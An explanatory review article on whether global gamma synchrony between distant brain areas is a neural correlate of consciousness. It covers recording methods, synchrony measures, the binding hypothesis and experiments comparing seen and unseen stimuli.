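# Global Gamma Synchrony as a Neural Correlate of Consciousness, and Whether a Computer Can Reproduce It

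## Gamma rhythms, synchrony and neural correlates

Global gamma synchrony is a pattern of brain activity in which fast electrical rhythms, roughly 30 to 100 cycles a second, keep a steady timing relation across distant areas. Since about 1990, some neuroscientists have proposed that conscious experience accompanies this pattern, or even consists in it. Experiments on perception have given the proposal some support, but recordings from people under anaesthesia or during a seizure count against it. Because the rhythms arise from the firing of nerve cells, which a computer can simulate, the proposal also raises the question of whether a simulation would reproduce the rhythms or only describe them, and whether the difference matters for consciousness.

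Gamma synchrony raises three questions: whether it accompanies consciousness, whether it causes or constitutes consciousness, and whether a digital computer can reproduce the dynamics behind it. Answering one does not answer the others. All three require knowing what the instruments measure, which is complicated because researchers use "gamma" for several different signals.

### From spikes to fields

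The inside of a resting neuron is about 70 millivolts more negative than the fluid around it. Input from other neurons pushes this voltage up or down. If the voltage rises past a threshold, channels in the cell membrane open, positively charged sodium ions rush in and the voltage jumps. Potassium ions then flow out more slowly and bring it back down. This pulse, called an action potential or spike, lasts less than about two milliseconds. It measures tens of millivolts inside the cell, but an electrode just outside records a pulse of opposite sign that measures only tens to hundreds of microvolts, according to *Revealing neuronal function through microelectrode array recordings*.

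The spike travels along the neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it sets off small currents in the receiving cells. These synaptic currents are slower than spikes and supply most of what an electrode detects from a distance. Ahmed and Cash (2013) describe the process in *Finding synchrony in the desynchronized EEG*. At an excitatory synapse, positive ions enter the cell from the surrounding fluid, which becomes slightly more negative at that point (a "sink"). The charge must leave the cell elsewhere along its length, making the fluid there slightly more positive (a "source"). An electrode in the tissue records the sum of all the sinks and sources near it, called the local field potential. A single neuron's synapses are spread all over its branches and act at different moments, so much of their effect cancels out.

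Some of the electrical current does not cancel because pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, stand parallel to each other, with long input branches on one side and cell bodies on the other. Their currents therefore line up and, according to *Electrophysiological correlates of the BOLD signal for EEG‐informed fMRI*, can add up to a source strong enough to record through the skull.

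Timing matters at least as much. Suppose 10,000 cells each contribute one unit of voltage, swinging up and down 40 times a second. If they all swing together, the total swings by 10,000 units. If each cell keeps its own random timing, the total is typically around 100 units, the square root of 10,000. The same cells, equally active, can therefore produce a recorded rhythm a hundred times larger when they are synchronized. For this reason Ahmed and Cash object to the traditional description of the alert brain's electrical activity as "desynchronized". Its fast rhythms are small, but a rhythm that an electrode can detect implies that some local group of cells is synchronized.

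Researchers record these fields in several ways. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses sensors outside the head that detect the magnetic field of the same currents. Both cover the whole head and track activity from one millisecond to the next, but they are poor at locating its source. Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, point out that different arrangements of active cortex can produce identical patterns on the scalp, and that both methods respond poorly to deep brain structures.

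Intracranial EEG avoids much of the blur. Surgeons place electrodes inside the skulls of people with drug-resistant epilepsy to find where their seizures start, and many of these patients agree to take part in experiments while the electrodes are in place. The electrodes may lie on the surface of the cortex (electrocorticography) or pass deep into the tissue (stereo-EEG). An ordinary contact reflects activity over some 3 to 5 millimetres of cortex, while a microelectrode covers 50 to 200 micrometres and can also pick up the spikes of single neurons. Stockart and colleagues estimate that the signal-to-noise ratio is 10 to 100 times higher than with scalp EEG. But clinicians choose the sites, coverage is patchy, and the occipital and parietal regions at the back of the brain, which are very important for vision, often get few electrodes. Testing a hypothesis about distant areas requires clean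 signals from many places at once, and no current method for recording from people fully provides them.

### Frequency, power and phase

Gallotto, Sack and colleagues (2017), in *Oscillatory Correlates of Visual Consciousness*, describe an oscillation by its frequency, amplitude and phase. Frequency is the number of cycles per second, measured in hertz (Hz). At 40 Hz, one cycle takes 25 milliseconds. Amplitude is the size of the swing, and power is the amplitude squared. Phase is the position within the cycle at a given instant, usually measured in degrees from 0 to 360. Two 40 Hz rhythms that differ in phase by 90 degrees are a quarter of a cycle apart, or about 6 milliseconds.

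Brain recordings mix many rhythms with noise. Fourier analysis splits the mixture into sine waves and gives the power at each frequency. Power falls steeply as frequency rises, so gamma is a faint part of the signal. Herbert Jasper and Howard Andrews seem to have introduced the term "gamma waves" in 1938 for activity at 35 to 45 Hz. They remarked that they had not yet observed these waves regularly enough to analyse them.

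Researchers disagree on where the gamma band begins and ends. Gallotto and colleagues put it at roughly 30 to 100 Hz, and Ahmed and Cash at 30 to 80 Hz. The band may also contain more than one rhythm. In *Large Visual Stimuli Induce Two Distinct Gamma Oscillations in Primate Visual Cortex* (2018), Murty, Shirhatti and colleagues showed large images to two monkeys and 15 people and found a slow gamma rhythm (25–45 Hz) alongside the known fast one (45–70 Hz). The fast rhythm was coherent only over short distances, while the slow one appeared to reflect processing over longer distances. A study that analyses only 50 to 80 Hz could therefore miss the rhythm most relevant to synchrony between distant areas.

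### Three signals with one name

Within a single area, groups of neurons can fire in repeated volleys, and the local field then swings at a fairly definite rate. This is a gamma rhythm in the strict sense. In a plot of power against frequency it forms a bump about 20 Hz wide. (How circuits of spiking neurons generate it is a matter for a later section.)

High-gamma activity appears in the same plot as a rise in power across a broad range, commonly 80 to 200 Hz, with no bump. Ray and Maunsell (2011), in *Different Origins of Gamma Rhythm and High-Gamma Activity in Macaque Visual Cortex*, distinguished the two by varying the size of a stimulus. They recorded from arrays of 96 electrodes in the primary visual cortex of two monkeys and showed the animals striped patches of six sizes. Larger patches make neurons in this area fire less, because the surroundings of a stimulus inhibit the response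 to its centre, but they also strengthen the gamma rhythm. As the patches grew, the bump near 50 Hz rose, while high-gamma power fell along with the firing rate. The pattern held even at sites where the electrode isolated almost no spikes, so high-gamma power seems to reflect the firing of a larger pool of cells around the electrode tip.

Frequency alone does not distinguish a gamma rhythm from the broadband signal. One of Ray and Maunsell's monkeys had a second true rhythm near 90 Hz, inside the usual high-gamma range, and when there was no rhythm, the broadband signal extended down to about 50 Hz. When a study reports that power between 70 and 150 Hz increased as a patient recognised a face, the safest interpretation is that neurons near the electrode fired more. The result does not require a rhythm, let alone one that several areas share.

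Phase synchrony is a relation between two signals, so it can't be measured from a single electrode. It also differs from power, since two areas with strong 40 Hz rhythms may drift freely relative to each other, while two weak rhythms may be perfectly synchronised. Gallotto and colleagues stress the distinction between synchronisation within a region and synchronisation across regions, because the same word is used for both. In a classic 1989 experiment, Charles Gray and colleagues found neurons 2 to 7 millimetres apart in cat visual cortex firing in synchrony at gamma frequencies. Physiologists reasonably describe that as long-range, but the hypothesis about consciousness concerns areas many centimetres apart, often in different lobes or hemispheres. Here "global gamma synchrony" always means phase synchrony between distant areas.

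### Measuring synchrony

The standard measure is the phase-locking value, or PLV. An experimenter repeats a trial N times, filters the signals from two sites to a narrow band, and reads off the phase at each site at a chosen moment. Subtracting one phase from the other gives a phase difference Δφₙ for each trial n. Bastos and Schoffelen (2016), in *A Tutorial Review of Functional Connectivity Analysis Methods and Their Interpretational Pitfalls*, picture each difference as an arrow whose direction is the angle. In the PLV every arrow has length one; the calculation averages the arrows and takes the length of the result:

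PLV = |(1/N) Σ exp(iΔφₙ)|

The term exp(iΔφₙ) is the arrow written as a complex number. The average has length 1 if all the arrows point the same way, and length 0 if they point evenly in all directions and cancel.

If four trials have phase differences of −10°, 0°, 10° and 20°, a spread of about 2 milliseconds at 40 Hz, the average arrow has a horizontal part of 0.977 and a vertical part of 0.086. Its length, the PLV, is 0.98, which is close to perfect locking. If the differences are instead 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the arrows point right, up, left and down, so they cancel and the PLV is 0. Four trials at exactly 90° would give a PLV of 1, because the PLV measures how consistent the difference is across trials, regardless of its size. Two areas can therefore be synchronous in this sense without peaking at the same instant.

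The PLV, however, is too high when there are few trials. Vinck, van Wingerden and colleagues (2010), in *The pairwise phase consistency*, calculate that two trials with random phases give an average PLV of 2/π, or about 0.64, even though there is no synchrony. To avoid this problem, they propose the pairwise phase consistency (PPC), which is the cosine of the angle between two trials' arrows, averaged over all pairs of trials. The cosine is 1 if the arrows agree, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.

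There is a short cut from one measure to the other. Squaring the length of the summed arrows gives N²·PLV². Multiplied out, the same square contains N terms in which an arrow meets itself, each equal to 1, and N(N − 1) terms in which it meets a different arrow, whose average is the PPC. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives

PPC = (N·PLV² − 1)/(N − 1)

For the closely grouped trials, the PPC is (4 × 0.9625 − 1)/3 = 0.95, and for the evenly scattered ones it is (0 − 1)/3 = −0.33. Allowing negative values removes the bias, because random phases give a PPC that is sometimes a little above zero and sometimes a little below, and the average over many samples is zero. Four trials are enough to show the arithmetic, but *Movement-related coupling of human subthalamic nucleus spikes to cortical gamma* advises a sample of more than 50. The PPC estimates the square of the PLV, so with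 plenty of data a PLV of 0.5 corresponds to a PPC of about 0.25, and the smaller number does not indicate weaker synchrony.

This matters for consciousness research because in many perception experiments the participant's performance determines how many trials count as "seen". Suppose someone sees a faint image on 40 trials and misses it on 200, with no synchrony on any of them. By the formula, the typical PLV would be about 0.16 for the seen trials and 0.07 for the unseen ones. The seen trials would look more than twice as synchronous only because there are fewer of them. Experimenters can avoid this by using the PPC or by matching the numbers of trials.

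The PLV discards amplitude, but a stronger rhythm stands out better from the noise and so gives a cleaner estimate of phase. An increase in power can therefore raise the measured synchrony even if the coupling between the areas has not changed. The name PLV also covers two different calculations, a practice that *On the interpretation of synchronization in EEG hyperscanning studies* criticises. The original version compares phase differences across repeated trials at one moment after a stimulus, while the variant compares them across successive moments within one stretch of recording. Only the variant suits a patient under anaesthesia who is not responding to repeated stimuli. The original version is also ambiguous, because a flash of light can reset the rhythms of two areas independently, making their phase difference consistent from trial to trial even though neither area influences the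 other.

A high value on any of these measures shows that two recorded signals are statistically related, but the areas they come from may not be interacting. An unrecorded third area may be driving both, or both sensors may be picking up the same source, which is one of several recording errors that need separate treatment.

### What a neural correlate is

Stockart and colleagues define the neural correlates of consciousness (NCC) as the minimal neural mechanisms jointly sufficient for a particular conscious percept. "Sufficient" means that when the mechanisms operate, the experience occurs. "Minimal" excludes anything that could be removed without losing that sufficiency. Without this condition, the whole working brain would count as an NCC of seeing red. The definition does not require the mechanisms to be necessary, so in principle two different mechanisms could each suffice for the same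 experience. It is also much stricter than the ordinary meaning of "correlate". A brain signal that rises whenever someone sees a face is statistically correlated with the experience, but it may not be an NCC.

Researchers distinguish the content of consciousness from its level. Content is what a person experiences at a given moment, such as a face, a trumpet note or a pain. Level is the person's overall state, such as being awake, anaesthetised or comatose, which affects whether they experience anything and which contents can arise. Researchers study level by comparing these states. They study content mostly with the contrastive method, which holds the stimulus constant while the experience varies. For example, a person may consciously see an image at the threshold of visibility on some trials but not on others. Because the image is the same each time, it cannot explain a difference in brain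 activity between those trials.

A difference in brain activity between trials when people see an image and trials when they don't can have many causes other than conscious perception. People may have been more attentive before the trials when they see the image, and afterwards they remember it, think about it and press a button to report it. In no-report experiments, they don't press a button, and the experimenter infers what they perceive from other evidence, such as involuntary eye movements or later questioning. This removes some of the activity that follows perception but doesn't control for earlier attention. Stockart and colleagues observe that much less research has gone into separating neural correlates of consciousness from the processes that precede them.

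Gamma synchrony that correlates with an experience could therefore be related to it in any of four ways. It may be a prerequisite, which must occur before the experience can arise. It may be a constituent, part of what the experience physically is. It may be a consequence of the experience or of the processes underlying it. Or the two may have a common cause, such as a rise in arousal. Recording alone rarely separates these possibilities, so experiments that change the rhythm are especially informative.

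### Three claims, and what would count against them

The hypothesis about gamma synchrony covers three claims of different strength. The content claim is that global gamma synchrony is higher when a person consciously perceives a stimulus than when the same stimulus goes unperceived. The level claim is that such synchrony is present in conscious states and absent in unconscious ones. The identity claim is that consciousness consists in this synchrony.

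The level claim and the content claim could each be true without the other. If strong synchrony occurred under deep anaesthesia, the level claim would be false, but synchrony might still distinguish what an awake person sees from what that person misses. If synchrony were instead a steady feature of waking life, equally present whether or not a given image reached awareness, the level claim could be true and the content claim false. Even if both were true, they would not establish the identity claim, because an effect that always followed experience would be present and absent at the same times as a component of experience.

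If somebody clearly sees, hears or dreams while distant brain areas show no gamma synchrony, then global gamma synchrony is not necessary for consciousness. If the relevant kind of synchrony occurs in somebody who is having no experience, it is not sufficient. Either case would refute the identity claim, because if consciousness is this synchrony, neither can occur without the other. The content claim is harder to refute when it describes only an average difference between seen and unseen trials, since an average difference allows exceptions.

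Both kinds of counterexample are hard to obtain. Evidence of experience without synchrony depends on failing to detect synchrony, which instruments can miss. Scalp EEG could easily miss a brief episode of synchrony between two small groups of neurons, and an intracranial electrode detects nothing from areas it does not reach. A negative result is persuasive to the extent that the same equipment has been shown to detect synchrony of that size in other conditions. A defender can also narrow the claim to synchrony between particular areas or at particular frequencies, which is reasonable provided someone then tests the narrower claim on new cases.

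Finding synchrony without experience is difficult for different reasons. Researchers have to measure synchrony between areas, and neither a strong gamma rhythm in one area of an anaesthetised brain nor a burst of high-gamma activity directly shows whether areas are synchronised. They also have to establish that the person is unconscious. Unresponsive people may be dreaming, and some patients with brain injuries are aware but cannot move. Asking people afterwards helps, but someone who reports no experience may have had one and forgotten it.

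## Why theorists linked gamma synchrony to consciousness

The link began with the binding problem in vision, which is how the brain keeps track of which features belong to the same object. A monkey's cortex contains perhaps two dozen visual areas, and neurons in different areas respond to different features of a scene. Suppose a red ball rolls past a green cube. Neurons in area V4 respond to the colours and to fragments of the shapes, while neurons in area MT respond to the movement. Cells for red, green, round, square and moving are all active, but a list of the active cells doesn't show whether the moving object is red or green.

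Some neurons respond only to a particular combination of features. *Solving the binding problem* (Roelfsema, 2023) gives the example of a cell that responds only to red vertical lines. But the brain can't have a separate neuron for every combination, because there are far more possible combinations than neurons, and people easily see combinations they have never met before.

In 1981 the theorist Christoph von der Malsburg proposed that a neuron's firing rate signals how well the stimulus suits it, and the timing of its spikes signals which group it belongs to. The cells for red, round and moving would fire within a few milliseconds of each other, and the cells for green and square would fire together at other moments. A fraction of a second later the same cells could regroup to represent a different scene, so a limited number of neurons could represent an almost unlimited number of objects.

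### One bar or two

A 1989 experiment on cats by Charles Gray, Peter König, Andreas Engel and Wolf Singer seemed to show something like this. They recorded from small groups of neurons at several sites in the primary visual cortex of anaesthetised animals while bars of light moved across the field of view. Many neurons fired in rhythmic bursts, about 40 to 60 times a second.

The experiment became famous for a comparison involving sites about 7 millimetres apart, which responded to different parts of the visual field. According to Shadlen and Movshon's summary in *Synchrony Unbound* (1999), the correlation between the sites was strongest when one long bar swept across both parts of the field, weaker when a separate short bar crossed each part, and weakest when the two short bars moved in opposite directions. Neurons that each respond to only a small region receive much the same input from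 one long bar as from two short bars moving the same way. The difference in synchrony therefore seemed to depend on whether the cat was looking at one object or two.

Some critics suspected that the anaesthetic had produced the rhythm. Gray and Viana Di Prisco (1997) found synchronous oscillations in the visual cortex of alert cats too, and these also depended on what the animals were looking at.

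### The 40 Hz hypothesis

According to *Binding and Consciousness* (Revonsuo and Newman, 1999), Francis Crick and Christof Koch were the first to tie binding explicitly to a theory of consciousness. People seem to see a single coherent scene, yet no one area of the brain has neurons corresponding to everything they see. In *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness* (1990), Crick and Koch inferred that visual awareness must correspond to cooperative activity across many areas, and proposed how it could arise.

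In Crick and Koch's account, attention first selects a conspicuous location, perhaps using a map in the thalamus, a deep brain structure that exchanges signals with most of the cortex. Feedback then synchronises the neurons in several visual areas that respond to the object at that location. Crick and Koch called the resulting rhythm "40 Hz", although they allowed it to vary between 35 and 75 Hz. Spikes that arrive together affect a receiving neuron more than the same number of scattered spikes, so synchrony increases the group's influence. Finally, the bound object enters working memory, which holds it for a few seconds. Crick and Koch suggested that the oscillation itself might activate this memory, but acknowledged that they had no experimental support for this.

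In Crick and Koch's proposal, synchrony was one part of a mechanism that also included attention and memory. They assumed that pain, hearing and other forms of consciousness use the same basic mechanism as vision, or one of a few such mechanisms. Without that assumption, a result about moving bars would have had little bearing on consciousness in general.

By 2003, in *A framework for consciousness*, Crick and Koch no longer regarded synchrony as sufficient for a neural correlate of consciousness. They proposed that coalitions, groups of neurons that support one another's firing, compete, and that the winning coalition embodies what a person is aware of. In their view, an object's features are bound because the neurons for them belong to the same coalition. Synchrony might help a coalition win, but the coalition might then sustain itself without synchrony, at least for a time. An object with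 no competitors, such as a single bar in an empty field, might never need synchrony. That example fits a little awkwardly with the 1989 experiment, in which a single bar produced the strongest synchrony.

By 2016 Koch had also given up on gamma activity as a marker, concluding that it had shown no power to predict consciousness, partly because many experiments had confused seeing a stimulus with attending to it. A year later, Gallotto and colleagues agreed that gamma activity is not exclusive to conscious states, but considered the evidence incomplete, noting that researchers had measured very different things, from power at one site to coherence between many.

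### Does synchrony bind features?

Shadlen and Movshon question whether synchrony solves the binding problem. At most, they argue, it could signal the solution. Before the cells for "red" and "moving" can fire together, the brain has to work out that the red thing is the one moving, and the hypothesis doesn't explain how. In a heap of overlapping arrows, for example, two edges may line up and share a colour although they belong to different arrows. Neurons in the primary visual cortex each respond to only a tiny patch of the image, so they would group these edges wrongly. Higher areas have the information to sort them out, but then the answer already exists there, and it is unclear why the brain would send it back to the primary visual cortex as synchrony.

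The label would also be hard to read. Suppose a neuron has ten inputs, each firing at random 10 times a second. Together they deliver 100 spikes a second, or an average of 0.5 in any 5 milliseconds. The probability that at least three more spikes follow a given spike within 5 milliseconds is

1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2) ≈ 0.014

Groups of four therefore occur by chance only about once a second, and a neuron that responded to them would be signalling something unusual. But Shadlen and Movshon estimate that a real cortical neuron receives direct excitation from roughly 1,000 neighbours. At the same firing rate, those neighbours would deliver about 50 spikes every 5 milliseconds by chance, and the neuron could not distinguish a few synchronised spikes from the rest.

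Synchrony also provides only a few labels. If neurons synchronise to within 5 to 10 milliseconds, one 25-millisecond cycle has room for two to five separate groups. Crick and Koch had seen this limit as support for the hypothesis, because people can attend to only a few things at once. Shadlen and Movshon took it to mean that synchrony added very little information.

They had doubts about the data too. The original report of the one-bar effect at 7 millimetres showed only two cases. A long bar also excites the neurons between the two sites, and those neurons could link the sites whether or not the animal perceives a single object. Singer's group and a few others found oscillations at about half their recording sites, while most laboratories found them at 2 to 5 per cent of theirs.

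Defenders of the hypothesis reply that firing rate alone can't show which features go together, because the ball and the cube both make neurons fire strongly. *Oscillations, Synchrony, and Neuronal Codes* accepts that neurons dedicated to particular combinations of features help with this, but argues that they are not enough without a further mechanism. On the problem of reading the label, *Neural synchrony in cortical networks* (Uhlhaas, Pipa and colleagues, 2009), a review from Singer's laboratory, cites evidence that cortical neurons respond more readily to synchronised input. This only partly answers the objection, because a neuron that responds more strongly to synchrony may still be unable to tell meaningful synchrony from chance synchrony.

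The same review lists five monkey studies of perceptual grouping that failed to support the hypothesis, and it reports a new experiment. Macaques watched an array of small striped patches whose orientations changed every 400 milliseconds. At a predictable moment, some of the patches lined up to form a closed figure, and the monkey had to release a lever. Gamma activity near 50 Hz rose in the primary visual cortex as that moment approached, but it rose just as much in control trials where no figure appeared and the monkey responded to a change in the colour of a spot. The rhythm seemed to reflect the animal's readiness to respond, and Uhlhaas and colleagues found no simple relation between gamma synchrony and binding.

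Roelfsema, who worked with Singer on binding by synchrony in the 1990s, now rejects the idea. In one study he cites, monkeys mentally traced a curve while ignoring a second one, a task that requires grouping the pieces of the first. Gamma synchrony did not occur. Neurons in the primary visual cortex were only weakly correlated, on a slower timescale, and no more strongly for two pieces of the same curve than for pieces of different curves. Roelfsema concludes that the brain binds features by raising the firing rates of all the neurons that represent the attended object. If attention raises the rates for one object at a time, the ambiguity that worried Singer's group largely disappears.

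Roelfsema also argues that gamma synchrony between neurons disappears within a few millimetres, which is a problem for any theory that relies on synchrony between distant brain areas, whether or not it involves binding. But some human EEG and MEG studies report gamma synchrony between lobes, so the disagreement is partly about what those methods detect.

### Binding without awareness, awareness without binding

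Even if synchrony did bind features, the step from binding to consciousness would still need an argument. If the brain binds the features of both the ball and the cube but a person notices only the ball, binding can't explain the difference. McGill University's *Neuronal Assemblies and Synchronization of Brain Activity* raises this point, and Uhlhaas and colleagues also accept that explaining the unity of experience is not enough to explain consciousness.

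The 1989 experiment may be an example of binding without awareness, since the cats were anaesthetised, though Crick and Koch noted that nobody knew the animals' exact state. Masked words may be another example. When an experimenter flashes a word between two patterns, people may be unable to report it, yet it can still affect how quickly they respond to a later word. Their brains must have combined the letters in the right order. But readers have seen familiar words thousands of times, and Crick and Koch thought that practice builds such combinations into the brain's wiring, so that the brain can bind them without synchrony. A stronger example would be an unfamiliar combination of features that the brain binds without the person being aware of it.

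Awareness can occur when binding goes wrong. Roelfsema describes an experiment by Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt in which people briefly saw coloured letters while concentrating on digits. Shown a blue T and a brown R, someone might report a brown T. The features were combined incorrectly, but a brown T is still a bound object. Balint's syndrome, which usually follows damage to both sides of the brain around the parietal cortex, is a more extreme case. As Shadlen and Movshon describe it, people with the condition perceive only unpredictable parts of a scene, but they are conscious of those parts.

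Simpler experiences may not involve this kind of binding. For example, a person looking at a cloudless sky sees little more than blue. Crick and Koch tentatively proposed that people also have a "fleeting awareness" of the scene outside the focus of attention. It would be rich in detail but last only a fraction of a second, and it would not require the brain to bind new combinations of features. If it exists, then some awareness does not depend on 40 Hz binding, even under their original theory.

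Using synchrony to label objects is also in tension with using it to explain the unity of experience. Synchrony can label the ball and the cube only if the cells for one fire out of step with the cells for the other. But a person can see both at once, as parts of one scene. If firing in step is what unites an experience, all those cells should fire together, and synchrony could no longer distinguish the two objects. Crick and Koch avoid this conflict by proposing that attention binds one object at a time. Other theorists gave synchrony a different role.

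### What later theories claim

In the 1990s the neurophysiologist Rodolfo Llinás developed a theory about loops between the thalamus and the cortex. Some loops pass through the parts of the thalamus that relay sensory signals, and they supply the content of experience. Others pass through more diffusely connected parts and supply a general context of alertness. On Llinás's account, a person is conscious when both kinds of loop are active in step at about 40 Hz. The brain generates this rhythm internally and can sustain it in dreams, when the senses contribute little. Synchrony is therefore a mechanism of consciousness in his theory, because it brings content and context together.

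Francisco Varela also treated synchrony as a mechanism, but on a larger scale. He proposed that each moment of experience depends on a temporary assembly of distant brain areas held together by phase synchrony. Each assembly soon dissolves, and another replaces it. He and his colleagues studied the gamma band most closely, but the theory doesn't restrict an assembly to a single frequency.

Singer and Engel consider synchrony a condition of awareness because it also helps to select signals. Synchronised neurons have more effect on the cells they contact, so their signals are more likely to spread and enter working memory. Uhlhaas and colleagues suggest that local synchrony could support unconscious processing, and long-distance synchrony conscious processing. They leave open whether the first burst of long-distance synchrony is already the correlate of awareness or only starts the process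 that leads to it. *Closer To Truth's Singer and Melloni’s Large-Scale Synchrony*, a summary that Lucia Melloni approved in 2025, makes the much bolder identity claim that consciousness is the brain's large-scale synchrony.

In two of the best-known theories of consciousness, synchrony is only a marker of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), which Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed from an idea of Bernard Baars, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Brief synchrony between sensory areas and the front of the brain should accompany the broadcast, but it is the broadcast that makes the information conscious. Integrated information theory (IIT), which Giulio Tononi proposed, identifies consciousness with the integrated cause-effect structure of a physical system. Its supporters expect gamma synchrony within the back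 of the cortex for as long as a person sees an image. Experimenters have since tested this prediction against GNWT's. But according to IIT, neurons that are silent but able to fire can also contribute to an experience, so a missing rhythm would not by itself prove that consciousness is absent.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz gives gamma a more central role. He builds on Ray Jackendoff's view that people are conscious of an intermediate level of processing, such as a ball seen from a particular angle, and not of raw patches of light or the abstract category "ball". Prinz adds that such a representation becomes conscious when attention makes it available to working memory, and that neurons achieve this by firing in step at gamma frequencies. On this view, the gamma pattern is physically part of the conscious state. But the theory requires synchrony only among the cells that jointly represent a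 feature, often within one area, so it could be true without global gamma synchrony.

Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, attributes gamma synchrony to dendrites, the input branches of neurons. Gap junctions, channels that let current pass directly between cells, can join dendrites into a continuous web. Hameroff proposes that the voltage across such a web rises and falls together at gamma frequencies, and that consciousness moves through the brain as the junctions open and close. In the wider theory he developed with the physicist Roger Penrose, the conscious event itself is a quantum process in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons, and gamma synchrony marks when and where these events occur. Uhlhaas and colleagues agree that even weak coupling through gap junctions can greatly strengthen synchrony, but they consider this mechanism plausible only within local networks. They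 suggest that the brain would need another mechanism, such as a relay through the thalamus, to synchronise areas in different hemispheres.

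## Experiments comparing seen and unseen stimuli

To test the content claim, experimenters have to measure synchrony between distant areas both when people see a stimulus and when they miss it. Many of the experiments cited for or against the claim measured only gamma power at single sites. Of the studies that measured long-distance synchrony, some found it in the gamma band and others only at slower frequencies.

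### Rivalry and ambiguous pictures

When an experimenter shows a different image to each eye, people usually see one image for a moment and then the other. This effect, called binocular rivalry, lets researchers compare brain activity as perception changes while the images stay the same.

In 1997 Pascal Fries, working with Singer and others, studied rivalry in awake cats that had a squint. They showed each eye a pattern moving in a different direction, recorded from the primary visual cortex, and judged which pattern the cat perceived from its eye movements. Gallotto and colleagues recount that gamma synchrony indicated which image the cat was perceiving. *Human visual cortical gamma reflects natural image structure* reports that gamma rose for the perceived pattern and fell for the suppressed one, while firing rates hardly changed. The cats did not have to press a button or remember anything,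 so the act of reporting is unlikely to explain the difference. But the synchrony was within visual cortex, so the result doesn't show whether distant areas synchronise as well.

In 1999, Eugenio Rodriguez, Francisco Varela and colleagues looked for synchrony over longer distances. They recorded EEG while ten people looked at Mooney faces, stark black-and-white pictures that most people recognise as faces when upright but see as meaningless blotches when upside down. About a quarter of a second after an upright picture appeared, distant electrodes became more synchronised in the gamma band. The synchrony then broke down, and a second burst occurred when people pressed a button to respond. The experiment did not purely compare seeing with not seeing, because an upside-down picture is a different stimulus, and people who missed the face still saw the blotches.

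*To Perceive or Not Perceive* (Castelhano, Rebola and colleagues, 2013) used similar pictures but varied when people discovered the hidden object. Gamma activity rose around the moment of discovery, well before people pressed a button to report it, so the button press probably did not cause the rise. The rise was in gamma activity, not in synchrony between areas.

Doesburg, Green and colleagues (2009), in *Rhythms of Consciousness*, measured synchrony between brain areas. Nine people viewed a different complex pattern with each eye and pressed a button to show which one they were seeing. In the EEG, activity at 35–45 Hz came in bursts, one 540–600 milliseconds before the button press and another 220–280 milliseconds before it. The estimated sources of these bursts included areas of the frontal and parietal cortex. Many of these sources were more closely phase-locked during the bursts than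 during the lull between them, especially in the later burst. A part of the right temporal lobe that processes complex patterns was active only in the later burst, so Doesburg and colleagues think the new image entered awareness then. In their view, the brain assembles a new gamma-synchronised network several times a second, and each network is an opportunity for a new experience.

Several problems weaken this result as support for the content claim. The participants always saw one pattern or the other, so the experiment did not compare seeing with not seeing. The left motor cortex, which controls the hand that pressed the button, became active in the same burst as the temporal region, so a new percept and a planned movement are hard to tell apart. Gamma power also rose in both bursts, which may have inflated the measured synchrony. Finally, each pattern dominated for only about 0.8 seconds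 on average, and often much less, so the earlier burst may sometimes have belonged to the previous switch.

### A masked word

*Synchronization of Neural Activity across Cortical Areas Correlates with Conscious Perception* (Melloni, Molina and colleagues, 2007) provides the clearest evidence for an early, brief and widespread rise in gamma synchrony. Fifteen people compared pairs of words. Each trial began with a 67-millisecond mask, a pattern of squares and diamonds. The first word then appeared for 33 milliseconds, followed by another 67-millisecond mask. About half a second after the first word, a second word appeared, and the person pressed one of two buttons to indicate whether the words were the same.

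Melloni and colleagues showed the first word for the same length of time on every trial and changed only the brightness of the masks, which made the word visible on some trials and invisible on others. People answered correctly on 94.5 per cent of trials with visible words, but on only 52.2 per cent with invisible words, which was no better than guessing.

The comparison is most useful if the brain still processes the invisible words. Otherwise, any difference might only show that the visible words reached the cortex and the invisible ones did not. Melloni and colleagues checked this with twenty other people, who judged whether a clearly visible word named something natural or man-made. Just before it, a masked word appeared that nobody could see. People answered 15 milliseconds faster when both words came from the same category, so their brains must have processed some of the hidden word's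 meaning.

A brighter mask produces a different brain response whether or not there is a word, so the experimenters also ran control trials with the same masks and a blank screen in place of the word. They subtracted the EEG on these trials from the EEG on the matching word trials, which should leave mainly the response to the word. They then calculated the PLV for all 2,016 pairs of the 64 electrodes and averaged the results. The design had 80 trials in each condition, so the PLV's bias should not favour either.

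The first difference appeared 80 to 130 milliseconds after the word, when average synchrony at 50–57 Hz was higher for visible words (p = 0.044) but gamma power was not significantly higher (p = 0.448). Visible words synchronised many pairs of electrodes over the occipital, parietal and frontal lobes, both within and between hemispheres, while invisible words synchronised only a few. Local processing therefore looked much the same in both conditions, but coordination between sites differed.

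Later responses to visible and invisible words also differed. From 130 milliseconds, visible words produced a larger positive voltage over the front and centre of the scalp, which researchers associate with updating working memory. A slow rhythm of 5–6 Hz strengthened over the frontal lobes while people held the word in mind. Another burst of gamma synchrony, this time with increased power, occurred 10 to 40 milliseconds after the second word appeared. That is too soon to be a response to the second word, so Melloni and colleagues suggest that people were anticipating it, because it always came at the same moment.

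Remembering a word and comparing it with another take longer than a tenth of a second, so the first burst of synchrony is unlikely to be a consequence of those processes. It could still be a prerequisite of awareness rather than part of it. Melloni and colleagues propose that it allows the word to enter consciousness, but leave this question open.

The statistical evidence for the burst is fairly weak. A p-value of 0.044 is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the experimenters chose the time and frequency range by searching the same data for differences, which tends to make a result look stronger than it is. The burst is also very short, lasting 50 milliseconds, or fewer than three cycles at 53 Hz. Each estimate of phase used 128 milliseconds of recording, so the true onset could be tens of milliseconds earlier or later than 80 milliseconds. Subtracting the mask-only trials completely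 removes the effect of the masks only if the responses to the mask and the word add together. Masks hide words by interfering with the response to them, so some effect of the masks probably remained.

*Neuronal integration in visual cortex elevates face category tuning* (2012) found a similar pattern with faces. Visible and invisible faces produced such similar responses in the visual cortex that the activity for one could be used to detect the other. Only the visible faces changed the synchronisation of oscillations and increased connectivity between higher and lower visual areas. This supports the idea that awareness depends on coordination between areas, but these visual areas are much closer together than the occipital and frontal lobes.

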